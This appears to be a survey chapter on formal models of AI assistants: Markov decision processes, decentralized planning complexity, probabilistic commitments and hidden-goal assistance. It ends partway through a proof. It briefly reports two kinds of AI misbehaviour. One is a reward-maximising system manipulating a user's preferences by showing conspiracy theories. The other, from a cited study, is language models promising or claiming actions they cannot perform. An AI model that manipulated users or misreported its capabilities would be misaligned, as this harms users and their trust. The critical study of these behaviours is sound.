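# Formal models of AI assistants that help a human pursue goals

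## What a formal model of assistance contains

A formal model of assistance is a mathematical description of two decision-makers, a human and an assistant that acts for the human's benefit. The assistant's actions change what the human can achieve, and whether a change counts as help depends only on the human's preferences. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and human–computer interaction have built such models for mouse cursors, vocabulary tutors and robot arms.

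The everyday notion of an assistant is broader than the formal one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial agent that converses in ordinary language, and plans and acts for a user across one or more domains as the user would expect. A mathematical model usually leaves out the conversation and replaces the user's expectations with a number for every outcome. This loses a good deal, but it lets researchers ask what the best possible assistant would do and how far a given assistant falls short of it.

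### A helper at a gate

A person stands in the middle of a long corridor with a gated exit at each end. A helper can open either gate, but opening one locks the other for good. The person gains 10 points for leaving through the exit they want and nothing if it is locked. They lose one point for each round the helper waits before opening a gate.

If the helper knows that the person wants the right-hand exit, it faces a Markov decision process, or MDP. The four main parts of an MDP are states (where the person is, which gate is open), actions (open left, open right, hold off), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action) and rewards (the points). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If older history matters, the modeller can include it in the state, but this makes the problem bigger.

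A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average total reward from following it. Opening the right-hand gate at once has a value of 10, while waiting one round first has a value of 9.

If the helper doesn't know the goal, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the helper can't see the whole state and receives only observations that depend on it. Here the hidden part of the state is the exit the person wants, and the helper observes one of the person's steps in each round it waits.

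Suppose the two exits are equally likely at the start, and that people step the wrong way one time in ten, perhaps to dodge a trolley or because they misread a sign. After each step, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which is a probability for each goal. After one step to the right, the probability that the person wants the right-hand exit is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9. A second step to the right raises it to about 0.988. If the second step were to the left instead, the probability would return to 0.5.

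The helper should watch one step and then open the gate on that side, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 points on average. Opening a gate without watching is worth 5. Watching longer lowers the expected score. At a belief of 0.9, opening the gate now is worth 9, while waiting for another step is worth about 8.5, even if the helper may look again when the steps disagree.

In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) work through a closely related problem. A user pushes a cursor left or right towards a target and errs with a small fixed probability. The assistant keeps a belief about the target and sets how far each push moves the cursor.

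A flat error rate ignores the fact that people tend to make fewer mistakes when the consequences are worse. A common refinement is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the value of the action to the human and β measures reliability. When β is zero, the human chooses at random, and as β grows, the choices approach perfection. With β at 1.1, a person choosing between two actions errs about one time in ten if the wrong action is worth two points less than the right one, and about one time in 80 if it is worth four points less.

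Regret is the reward lost relative to a benchmark, so a claim about regret has to state the benchmark. A helper who knew the goal would earn 10. Relative to that, the helper who watches one step has a regret of 2, losing one point to the delay and one to the chance of opening the wrong gate. The same policy has zero regret relative to the best helper who does not know the goal.

When the game repeats over T rounds, researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) measure regret by comparing the reward the human and assistant earned with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies, one for each, would have earned in hindsight.

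### Influence one way, information the other

In the corridor, the helper influences the person by opening gates, which changes where the person can go. Each step the person takes shifts the helper's belief about the person's preferences but does not itself change the gates.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats assistance as a signalling game, which allows the information passed from human to robot to be studied on its own. The human sends a message and the robot receives it. The robot is an assistant because it aims to maximise the human's utility.

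Strict one-way influence assumes that the assistant's actions change the human's circumstances, but the human's actions do not change the assistant's options or the costs and effects of those options. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) makes this assumption by giving the helper and the human separate MDPs and letting only the helper's MDP influence the other. The corridor example also satisfies the assumption, but it would not if the person could jam a gate by leaning on it.

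Many models assume only that the human's preferences are fixed, which is less demanding. The human can interfere with the assistant, but the assistant cannot change what the human wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, the human and robot take turns acting in a shared environment, so each can alter the other's situation, but the human's objective stays fixed. The two assumptions are logically separate, because an assistant that the human cannot affect might still persuade the human to want something else.

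A human's preferences can be fixed in advance without being constant. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the human can want something different in every round, but nature chooses the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so no action can influence it. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally if an adversary can instead choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds.

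If a model doesn't assume that the human's preferences stay fixed, the assistant may score well by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences and turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each later showing scores 100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him whenever there are more than two steps.

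The original Bob would want the system never to do this, and the converted Bob would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal under every reward function the person might come to have. Adding Bob's state of mind to the MDP does not help, because somebody still has to decide which Bob's reward function to use. They call the assumption of static preferences unrealistic, and for people it plainly is. Modellers keep it because without it "the best assistant" may have no agreed meaning.

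### Why the general problem is hard

So far, the corridor example has assumed that the person's steps have a known error rate. But real people also watch the helper. Someone who knows that the helper will act on their first step has a reason to take it carefully, and a helper who knows this should trust that step more. If care cuts the error rate to one in a hundred, the same step to the right justifies a belief of 0.99 instead of 0.9. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* states more generally that how the robot's belief changes depends on the human's entire policy, because that policy determines how likely each action was under each possible goal.

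To describe both sides at once, Gori and colleagues split an interface into a passive task and an active assistant. The task is whatever changes predictably when someone acts on it, such as a cursor on a screen, or the corridor with its gates. The assistant repeatedly chooses actions that reconfigure the task for the user's benefit. A round then has four turns:

1. The human observes and updates their internal state (beliefs, goals, memory).
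2. The human acts, and the task changes.
3. The assistant observes and updates its own internal state.
4. The assistant acts, and the task changes again.

Gori and colleagues show that this scheme is equivalent to a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own observations, actions and rewards. J(πH, πA) is the human's expected reward when the human follows policy πH and the assistant follows πA, and the best assistant is the πA that maximizes J. When both agents receive the same reward, the game is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP). Gori and colleagues keep the more general form, partly because an assistant usually has no direct access to the human's reward, and partly because a designer may want the assistant to give the long run more weight than the user does.

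A shared reward removes every conflict of interest, but the problem is still very hard to solve. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that solving a Dec-POMDP with a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and "complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. Since NEXP provably contains problems outside P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. Finding an exact solution probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

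Their proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must cover a grid so that neighbours match. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, which names a tile without seeing the other's position. The agents lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. They can guarantee a score of zero only if a valid tiling exists and both agreed on it beforehand. So finding the best joint policy means solving the whole puzzle, on a grid exponentially larger than its description. The difficulty arises because each agent's right move depends on what the other would do in situations the first agent never sees.

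Even for one exchange between human and assistant, there are many policies to search. With ten possible preferences, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, the formula in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gives 10²⁰ pairs of policies. If the interaction has no last step, no algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case. However, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a method that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

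Modellers therefore simplify their models. The table combines results from Bernstein and colleagues and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), all for a finite number of steps.

| What the modeller assumes | What this removes | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, private observations (Dec-POMDP) | Conflicts of interest | NEXP-complete |
| One decision-maker who sees part of the state (POMDP) | The other agent's choices | PSPACE-complete |
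| One decision-maker who sees the whole state (MDP) | Hidden information as well | P-complete |
| Two agents who cannot affect each other's states or observations, and whose observations together reveal the full state | Influence between the agents | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single shared goal state and uniform costs | Varied goals and costs as well | P-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If PSPACE is larger than P, as complexity theorists generally believe, POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm. Known exact methods for finite-horizon POMDPs take exponential time, which is slow but much faster than doubly exponential time.

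For assistance, the most useful step in the table is from two decision-makers to one. Gori and colleagues classify the cases by whose policy the modeller already knows. If the modeller knows the human's policy, the human becomes part of the environment, and designing the assistant becomes an MDP or a POMDP. If the modeller knows the assistant's policy, the task is to model the user, for instance someone typing with autocorrect. If both policies are known, the modeller only has to run a simulation, and if neither is known, the problem is still the full game.

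A model that fixes the human's policy cannot represent a human who learns the assistant's habits or acts differently in order to teach it. If the real user does adapt, the assistant's decision problem keeps changing, and the usual guarantees for MDP algorithms no longer hold.

Complete independence is too restrictive for most purposes, because an assistant that cannot affect the human's state cannot, for example, open a gate for them. A model could allow influence in one direction only, but the NP-completeness result may not hold for it, because that result assumes independence in both directions. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* also proves that another simplification, adding goal states, leaves the problem NEXP-complete if there are no other restrictions.

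### Four questions for every model

The models in the following sections simplify in different places, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What can the assistant change? It might be the human's physical situation, their information, or the range of options open to them. Gori and colleagues speak of augmentation when the assistant can bring about states of the task that the user cannot reach alone, as with the gates, and of delegation when either of them could make the same change.

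2. What does the assistant know of the preferences? In the corridor it knows that there are two candidates and how likely each is. Other assistants know the goal exactly, or have no list of candidates to start from.

3. How does the modeller assume the human acts? Without some assumption, behaviour reveals nothing about preferences. Steps to the right fit a person who wants the right-hand exit and walks sensibly, and they fit equally well a person who wants the left-hand exit and walks perversely. Assumptions range from perfect choice through Boltzmann rationality to more specific limits. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a user's response to a proposal depends on what they can reliably evaluate at that moment, and the assistant has to infer that as well.

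4. What has anyone proved, and at what computational cost? A theorem may promise the exact optimum, a fixed fraction of it, or a loss per round that shrinks to nothing. Some models come with experiments and no theorem. The running time matters as much as the promise, since an optimal policy that takes doubly exponential time to find is no use to the person in the corridor.

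## Probabilistic commitments from a helper to the person helped

The helper in the corridor only had to open gates, and its gates always opened. Most helpers have other work and sometimes fail. A person who depends on such a helper has to decide whether to head for the gate or leave another way, so they need to know roughly when the gate will open and how likely it is to open at all. The helper can tell them both by making a probabilistic commitment, which is a promise to bring about a condition by time T with probability at least p.

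Zhang and colleagues study which promise two cooperating software agents should settle on when only one of them can influence the other. They call the agent that promises the provider and the agent that benefits the recipient, and their main example is a chef who plates food for a waiter to deliver. Treating the provider as an assistant and the recipient as a human is an interpretation, and it doesn't fit perfectly. The assistant would not be selfless, because the provider has its own rewards and the best promise maximises the sum of both agents' rewards. The provider's rewards might stand for the assistant's other jobs, perhaps for other people. The recipient must also work out an optimal plan for every promise on offer, which is easier for a program than for a person. Some models have an explicit human in this role, such as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term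 Human Power* (2025), where a robot can commit itself to one task or another depending on which button a human presses.

### How the assistant's work reaches the human

The assistant and the human each have their own MDP, and both run for the same number of steps. The human's state has two parts, l and u. The first part, l, covers everything the human's own actions can change, such as where they are standing. The second, u, is a single yes-or-no condition that only the assistant can change, such as whether a gate is open. If the human takes action a, the probability of their next state (l′, u′) is

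P((l′, u′) | (l, u), a) = Pᵤ(u′ | u) × Pₗ(l′ | (l, u), a).

The human's action appears only in the second factor, so the human cannot open or shut the gate. The gate still affects them, because u also appears in the second factor. For example, a step to the left takes them through the gate only if it is open. Zhang and colleagues call the first factor the assistant's influence. The condition starts out false and stays true once it becomes true.

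This way of splitting the transition rule comes from the transition-decoupled POMDP, which Witwicki and Durfee (2010) devised in *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* for teams of loosely connected agents. The model divides the features of an agent's surroundings into those nobody controls (the time of day), those the agent controls (its position) and "nonlocal" features, which another agent controls but that affect what this agent's actions achieve. In the paper's example, a satellite can plan a route for a rover on a distant planet. The rover needs six hours to reach a certain site on its own, but usually three with a planned route.

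The rover can ignore nearly everything else about the satellite. Witwicki and Durfee prove that an agent can plan optimally if it knows how likely the nonlocal features are to change, given the history of the features it shares with others. *A Blog about Influence* (2022) makes the same point with the example of a cook. Other people need to consider the cook's timing when they plan, but they can ignore the cook's state of mind. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling extend the idea to a much wider class of games in *Influence-Based Abstraction for Multiagent Systems*.

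Agents can therefore search over influences instead of whole policies, which leaves fewer options because many policies have the same influence. With four agents in a chain, Witwicki and Durfee's exact search took 3,832 seconds on average. A search that considered influence probabilities only in steps of 0.1 took 209 seconds and kept 99% of the reward.

The model allows influence in both directions, including in cycles, provided that agents change one another's circumstances in turn and not within the same step. In the strict one-way case, only the assistant influences the human, through a single binary feature.

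### What counts as a promise

A full description of the assistant's influence would give the probability, at each step, that the gate is open. A commitment (T, p) constrains this probability only at time T, when it must be at least p.

A probabilistic commitment leaves the assistant free to change its plans. In *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) give the example of a rover that promises to leave an area by a deadline. It doesn't know at the start which rocks are worth sampling. As it learns more from its sensors, it can re-route, stay longer or leave early, as long as every new plan respects the promise. If it had promised a full timetable, it would have had to ignore much of what it learned.

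Durfee and Singh, in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, start from the fact that an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes can't guarantee a result, but can guarantee how it acts. An assistant keeps the promise (T, 0.8) by following a policy that has at least an 80% chance of opening the gate by time T. If the gate stays shut, the assistant may still have kept its promise, and the person can't tell from that one occasion whether it did.

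A promise is feasible if at least one policy keeps it. To find the highest feasible probability for a deadline T, the assistant temporarily replaces its rewards with a single point for having the gate open at T and solves its MDP again. The best average score is that probability. Only the assistant can do this calculation, since the human doesn't know the assistant's MDP.

Chat assistants often make commitments they cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent language models 293 requests for things like a reminder the next morning. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run again. Four small open models promised something impossible, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of their responses, and a frontier model did so in 4.4%. For a program that runs only when the user writes to it, the highest feasible probability of "I'll remind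 you tomorrow" is zero. Telling the small models explicitly when they run cut these failures nearly in half, which suggests that they failed partly because they lacked this information. Zhang and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the assistant knows its own MDP completely.

### Why only a few probabilities matter

A promise's value to the assistant is the most the assistant can earn from its own rewards while keeping the promise. The promise's value to the human is the most they can expect to earn by planning around it. To plan, the human needs to know when the gate might open, but the promise covers only one moment. So Zhang and colleagues have the human assume that the gate opens at exactly T with probability p, and otherwise never opens.

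In an example with one fixed deadline, the assistant's value depends on the probability p that it promises. The value is 10 if the assistant promises nothing, 9 at p = 0.5 and 6 at p = 0.8, the highest probability it can manage, and it changes linearly between these points. The human can walk to another exit, which is worth 2, or wait for the gate, which is worth 8 if it opens and nothing if it doesn't. The human's value is therefore max(2, 8p).

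The assistant's curve can never rise with p, because any policy that keeps a strict promise also keeps a looser one. The curve is also concave, meaning that each equal increase in p lowers it by at least as much as the one before. This is because the assistant can choose randomly between plans. For example, it could toss a coin at the start and follow its best plan for p = 0 on heads and its best plan for p = 0.8 on tails. The gate would then open in time with probability at least 0.4, and the assistant would earn 8, the average of the two plans' 10 and 6. Its best plan for p = 0.4 must do at least that well (here it earns 9.2).

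The segments are straight because the assistant computes its plan by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, and p appears in only one constraint, as the minimum total of these numbers over states where the gate is open at T. As p rises, the best solution changes at a constant rate until a different set of constraints limits it, and the slope changes at that point. Zhang and colleagues call these points breakpoints.

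The human's curve bends the other way. The value of any fixed plan is a straight line in p, because it equals p times what the plan earns if the gate opens plus (1 − p) times what it earns if the gate stays shut. The human picks the plan with the highest value at each p, so the curve is the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex. The curve never falls as p rises, because the model assumes that an open gate is never worse for the human than a closed one.

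Between two neighbouring breakpoints, then, the assistant's value is a straight line and the human's is convex, so their sum is convex as well. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends. The best promise for any deadline must therefore lie at a breakpoint of the assistant, with 0 and the highest feasible probability included. In the example, that leaves three candidates:

- p = 0 gives 10 + 2 = 12.
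- p = 0.5 gives 9 + 4 = 13.
- p = 0.8 gives 6 + 6.4 = 12.4.

The assistant should promise a probability of 0.5. The joint value is lowest, at 11.5, when p = 0.25, which is where the human changes plans. A promise at that level lowers the assistant's value by half a point and is too weak to help the human.

To find the breakpoints in its value, the assistant tests the midpoint of the range. If the value there lies exactly on the straight line between the two ends, concavity means the whole stretch is straight, and the assistant stops searching it. Otherwise, it splits the range and tests both halves. In the example, the search finds 0.5 after a few rounds and also returns 0.4 and 0.6, which are harmless extra candidates. A breakpoint a third of the way along would never fall exactly on a midpoint, so in practice the search has to stop at some small tolerance. The assistant repeats the search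 for every deadline.

This is far easier than solving a general Dec-POMDP, because each evaluation is one agent's planning problem and only the promise connects the two agents. The result is the best promise, but two agents who planned everything together could sometimes find a better joint policy.

### Asking the human to choose

So far the assistant has known the human's value for every promise. Suppose instead that it has a list of possible humans, each with their own MDP and probability. The first type is the human from before. The second type's other exit is worth 6 instead of 2, perhaps because they are standing closer to it, so their value is max(6, 8p). The assistant assigns probability 0.6 to the first type and 0.4 to the second.

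| Promised p | Assistant's value | Joint value, other exit worth 2 | Joint value, other exit worth 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 13.8 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

If the assistant has to decide alone, it should promise p = 0.5, for an average joint value of 13.8. If it instead offers the human a choice between p = 0 and p = 0.5, the first type would take 0.5, for a joint value of 13, and the second would take 0, for 16. The average is then 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 16 = 14.2. No menu can do better here, because each type gets the promise that suits it best.

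In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the assistant sends the human a short menu of k feasible promises, each with its value to the assistant. The human adds their own value for each promise and picks the one with the largest total. The human doesn't have to describe their goal or learn about the assistant's other duties. The human's choice only gives the assistant information, so the assistant still influences the human's task without the human influencing the assistant's.

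The value of a menu is its expected utility of selection, which is the joint value the human and the assistant can expect once the human has chosen. If the human always picks the best option, this is the highest joint value on the menu for each possible human, averaged over those humans. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best menu of any size needs only breakpoint promises. The assistant's breakpoints depend only on its own MDP, so it can find them before it knows anything about the human.

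Choosing the menu can still require a large search. With ten breakpoints for each of 20 deadlines, there are 200 possible promises and about 2.5 billion menus of five. A greedy method picks the best single promise first, then repeatedly adds the promise that improves the menu most, which takes fewer than 1,000 evaluations.

The greedy method works well because the value of a menu is submodular, meaning that a new promise adds no more value after the menu is extended than it did before. A new promise helps a given human only by the amount it beats the best promise already on the menu. Extending the menu can't make that best promise worse, so the gain from a new one can't grow. The same holds when averaging over possible humans. By a classic result on submodular functions, a greedy menu of size k achieves at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ of the best possible value. This bound is 75% for two promises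 and about 67% for five, and it falls towards 63% as menus grow. Submodularity also helps when an assistant and a human learn joint policies over repeated rounds.

This guarantee is weak. In the example, 75% of 14.2 is 10.65, and even the worst single promise in the table is worth more than that. The percentage also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so it means little if rewards can be negative. The greedy method does find the best menu in the example, picking 0.5 first and then 0. The main support for the method is its performance in experiments.

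### Two simulated tests

In the first set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues put the human in a corridor with ten positions and a gate near the left end. The human loses one point for each step and ten for bumping into the closed gate, and earns a bonus at the left end that varies from one possible human to the next. The assistant acts in a random MDP with ten states. The gate is open in one of them, but the assistant can never leave that state and earns nothing there, so by opening the gate early it gives up rewards it could have collected elsewhere. The researchers generated 50 such problems, each with ten possible humans.

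The breakpoint method ran fastest and produced about ten candidate probabilities per deadline. Evenly spaced probabilities gave menus of comparable quality only when the spacing was as fine as 0.02, which left about 37 feasible candidates per deadline. Greedy menus were nearly as good as the best menus, whether the assistant began with equal or unequal probabilities for the possible humans. This also held in a second round of questions after a first answer. No theorem limits how many breakpoints a problem can have, so the small numbers found here might not carry over to other problems.

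The second test used a kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*, with a counter separating the chef from the waiter. The chef chops a tomato and puts it on a plate while watching a pot that may boil over. The waiter collects the plate and delivers it, but loses reward for straying from a seated customer. The chef promises to have the tomato on the plate by a certain time, without knowing how much the waiter gains from a delivery or loses by leaving the customer. About five breakpoints per deadline were enough in this test.

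Zhang and colleagues then measured how well the chef and waiter did when they acted on the promise they had chosen. The scale ran from 0, the result with no promise, when both ignore the tomato, to 100, the result of a central planner who sees the whole kitchen and controls both agents. A single question offering two promises scored 99.6, nearly matching the central planner, and one offering five scored 99.8. Promises picked at random from the feasible ones scored 14.5.

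The kitchen suits the method unusually well because the plate is the only link between its two halves. In the random corridor problems, the best promise earned 90% of the central planner's reward, so coordinating through a single promise can lose about a tenth of the reward. A random feasible promise earned 82%, but this doesn't show that random promises are nearly as good, because the corridor percentages are measured from zero reward, while the kitchen's scale starts at the result without a promise. In both tests, all the recipients were programs that chose perfectly.

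### Keeping a gate open is harder than opening it

The human in this model simplifies the promise by assuming that the gate will open either at the deadline or never, although it may open earlier. This raises the question of how much the human can lose by planning on the wrong timing.

The loss is bounded when the promise is to open a gate. In *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), a person starts at position 5 of a corridor that runs from 0 to 14. They have 15 steps and earn a point for each one spent at either end. A gate stands between them and position 0. If it were always open, they would go left and earn 10 points, and if it were always shut, they would go right and earn 6.

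Now suppose the assistant promises to open the gate by step 9 with certainty. Someone who takes this literally expects to reach the left end at step 10 and the right end at step 9, so they go right. The gate actually opens at step 4, but by then the person is at position 9, and turning back makes no sense. They earn 6 when they could have earned 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from the cautious reading is at most the difference in value between a gate that is always open and one that is always shut, which is 4 points here. The loss is limited because an unexpected opening can't hurt the person. If the gate opens early, they can carry on as if it hadn't, or switch to something better. On average, they will therefore get at least the value they calculated from the promise.

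The result changes when the gate starts open and the assistant promises to keep it open until time T with probability at least p, which is called a maintenance commitment. The assistant's problem is almost the same as before, with the same kind of constraint in the same linear program. These promises are hard to coordinate because of how the human interprets them, though earlier researchers had attributed the difficulty to the assistant's side.

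The matching cautious reading is that the gate may close at the first step, and that if it doesn't, it will stay open until the deadline. In the same corridor, with a deadline of 7 and a promised probability of zero, the same person expects the gate to close at once and takes a step to the right. When it stays open, they conclude that they have until step 7 and turn back. The gate closes at step 6, when they are standing in front of it, and not enough time is left to reach the other end. They earn nothing, whereas walking straight to the gate would have earned 10 and ignoring it would have earned 6.

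The 2023 article by Zhang and colleagues contains failures less extreme than the probability-zero example, which a critic could fairly call contrived because such a promise is hardly a promise. They tried five ways of reading a promise, including one that assumes the gate closes at the worst possible moment and one that spreads the risk evenly over time. For maintenance promises, all five could lead to a loss greater than the gate was worth, in one case with a promised probability of 0.3. They believe no reading of a single-deadline maintenance promise has a bound of this kind, but they haven't proved it.

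They also tested promises that agents would have good reason to choose, using 2,500 random pairs of agents in each of four settings. When the promise was to open a gate, the cautious reading lost at most 0.4% of the gate's worth on average. When the promise was to keep a gate open, no reading kept the loss below 1% in every case. Spreading the risk evenly lost from 0.01% to 9.5%, and assuming the gate would stay open until the last moment lost up to 50%.

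In a further experiment in the 2020 maintenance paper, the assistant gave probabilities for the first step and the halfway point as well as for the deadline. The added detail sharply reduced the losses for maintenance promises and made less difference to opening ones. It also left the assistant less free to change its plans, and preserving that freedom was the main reason for keeping the promise brief. The paper leaves open how many time points are worth this loss of freedom.

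### If the other assumptions fail

If a gate opens and later closes, the helper must make two promises, one to open it and one to keep it open long enough, and the results above cover each kind only separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the two deadlines are close together, the human may do better to expect the gate to open early, since the chance of using it for longer can outweigh the risk of a wasted trip. Several possible conditions are easier to handle than one that reverts. When the chef could promise any one of three dishes, the same theorems held for each dish and the scores barely changed.

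With longer chains of promises, the model no longer has influence running only one way. In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents in Minecraft exchange proposals that list the sender's steps and the steps it wants its partner to take after a handover. The partner is committed to its steps only once the software has confirmed that the goods arrived. These promises carry no probabilities, so an inventory check can show whether an agent delivered. The researchers check separately whether the task succeeded, since two agents can faithfully carry out a bad agreement. Agreeing on several steps at once, instead of one at a time, raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 91.3% to 98.1%.

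The menu relies on the human to answer honestly, giving the assistant's costs the same weight as their own gains. Suppose the assistant in the worked example offers all three promises and the human considers only their own gains. Both types then choose p = 0.8, because it is worth 6.4 to them, and the joint value drops to 12.4, below the 13.8 the assistant could have had without asking. The assistant can prevent this by leaving that promise off the menu, but it has to know that the human is selfish. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) drops the common goal. Its agents are self-interested and learn which joint plans to propose and accept, and a plan binds them only if everyone agrees.

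Careless answers do less damage. If the human picks the wrong option from the menu of two, the joint value falls by one point for either type, so asking is better than the helper deciding alone as long as the human errs less than 40% of the time. However, the proof that menus are submodular assumes that the human makes no errors.

The last assumption is that the person's real preferences are on the assistant's list of possibilities. If they aren't, the method still works better than one might expect, because the person answers using their real preferences and not the assistant's guess. Someone who values the gate at 15p, with no other exit worth taking, would pick 0.5 from the menu of two, for a joint value of 16.5. They would have preferred 0.8, for 18, but it wasn't on the menu. A menu of all three breakpoints would have suited them, and would suit anyone else for whom an open gate is no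 worse than a closed one. With 200 breakpoints, that menu is too long to read, and the assistant must again guess which few to show. The method also needs a person with time to answer. If the assistant can't ask, it has to infer what the person wants from what they do.

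## Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An assistant that can't ask a person what they want can still learn about their goal by watching what they do. A doorman who sees a resident cross the lobby can open the door the resident seems to be heading for. If the resident turns aside, the doorman learns a little more about where they are going. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models such situations mathematically. Fern and colleagues published a shorter version in 2007, with two experiments on human subjects. The main theorems, on how hard the problem is and how well a simple assistant can do, are in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010).

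### The hidden-goal MDP

A hidden-goal MDP describes one episode of help. The episode begins with a random starting state and a random goal for the human, drawn from a finite list. The human and the assistant then take turns, each with their own set of actions, until one of them reaches the goal or time runs out. The assistant can usually pass. It sees the state and every action the human takes, but never the goal. Each action has a reward, which can be negative and may depend on the state and the goal, and the assistant tries to maximise the total.

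The human follows a fixed policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The policy doesn't have to be good. It depends only on the current state and the goal, so the human doesn't remember earlier steps or consider what the assistant will infer from an action. But the assistant needs a memory, because an action the human took ten steps ago may still be the best clue to the goal.

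Because the human's policy is fixed, the assistant is the only decision-maker. Each possible goal defines a different MDP over the same states, in which each transition combines the assistant's action with the human's reply. The assistant has to act without knowing which MDP it is in, so its problem is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, and the goal stays the same for the whole episode.

The human and the assistant act on the same world, so each can change what the other is able to do next. But the human's goal is fixed, because any transition that changes it has probability zero in the model.

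### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Fern and Tadepalli prove that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as for POMDPs in general, even though so little is hidden. This holds even when the transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible outcome. Planning over a short horizon in a deterministic POMDP is only NP-complete, but the assistant's problem remains PSPACE-complete because the human's policy can be random.

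The proof turns a logic puzzle into a helping problem. In the puzzle, two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and the question is whether the second player can make every clause of a formula true whatever the first player does. This puzzle is PSPACE-complete. In the helping version, each clause is a possible goal, and the human secretly picks one at random. The human sets their variables by tossing a coin, the assistant sets the others, and the assistant earns a point if the human's clause ends up true.

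Suppose the human sets x, the assistant then sets y, and the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y". The assistant can earn the point every time by setting y to the opposite of x. Adding a third clause, "x or not y", makes this impossible. If the coin makes x false, the first clause is satisfied only if y is true and the third only if y is false, so the best average score drops to 5/6. In general, an assistant can average a full point only if it can respond to every sequence of coin tosses in a way that satisfies all the clauses at once, so finding out whether a perfect score is possible requires solving the puzzle.

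The human in this proof gives no useful clue to the goal until it's too late to help. Fern and Tadepalli call such problems pathological compared with those a real assistant is likely to face, and they look for restrictions that exclude them.

### Helper actions

The restricted model is the helper-action MDP, which makes three assumptions:

- The human is competent alone. In each state, some actions are acceptable for their goal, and they always choose one of these, so their behaviour is evidence of what they want.
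- The human accepts useful help. If the assistant's offer matches an acceptable action, they take that action.
- Useless help does no harm. The human can ignore it and carry on as if nobody had offered.

Every human action a has a matching helper action h, such as opening a door that the human would otherwise have to open. The assistant offers one helper action before each human action. The only reward is a bonus of 1, which the human earns by taking action a immediately after the assistant offers h. An offer can affect which of several acceptable actions the human takes, but not where any action leads.

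The corridor with two gates breaks the third assumption, because opening one gate locks the other. Doors that swing shut after a moment satisfy it, and so does a file menu that suggests folders. Fern and Tadepalli also mention autocomplete and Microsoft's paperclip, the animated character that offered advice in Office. The paperclip's reputation suggests that people may be annoyed even by help they can ignore, but the model assigns no penalty to this annoyance.

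Finding the exact optimum remains PSPACE-complete even with these restrictions. The proof uses the same puzzle, but the coin tosses now come from the environment. The human accepts every offer until the last, which they accept only if their clause is true. The restrictions do, however, provide a guarantee for a very simple assistant.

### Each wrong guess halves the possibilities

An assistant that knew the goal could make an acceptable offer every time, so regret relative to that assistant is the number of offers the human refuses.

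The simple assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the human has done so far. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that offer would be acceptable. It then makes the offer with the largest total. This policy is myopic, meaning it considers only whether the human will accept the next offer and ignores what the assistant might learn from a refusal.

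Fern and Tadepalli prove that the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior over goals. If p(g) is the prior probability of goal g, the entropy is the sum over all goals of p(g) × log₂(1/p(g)), a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The proof is short:

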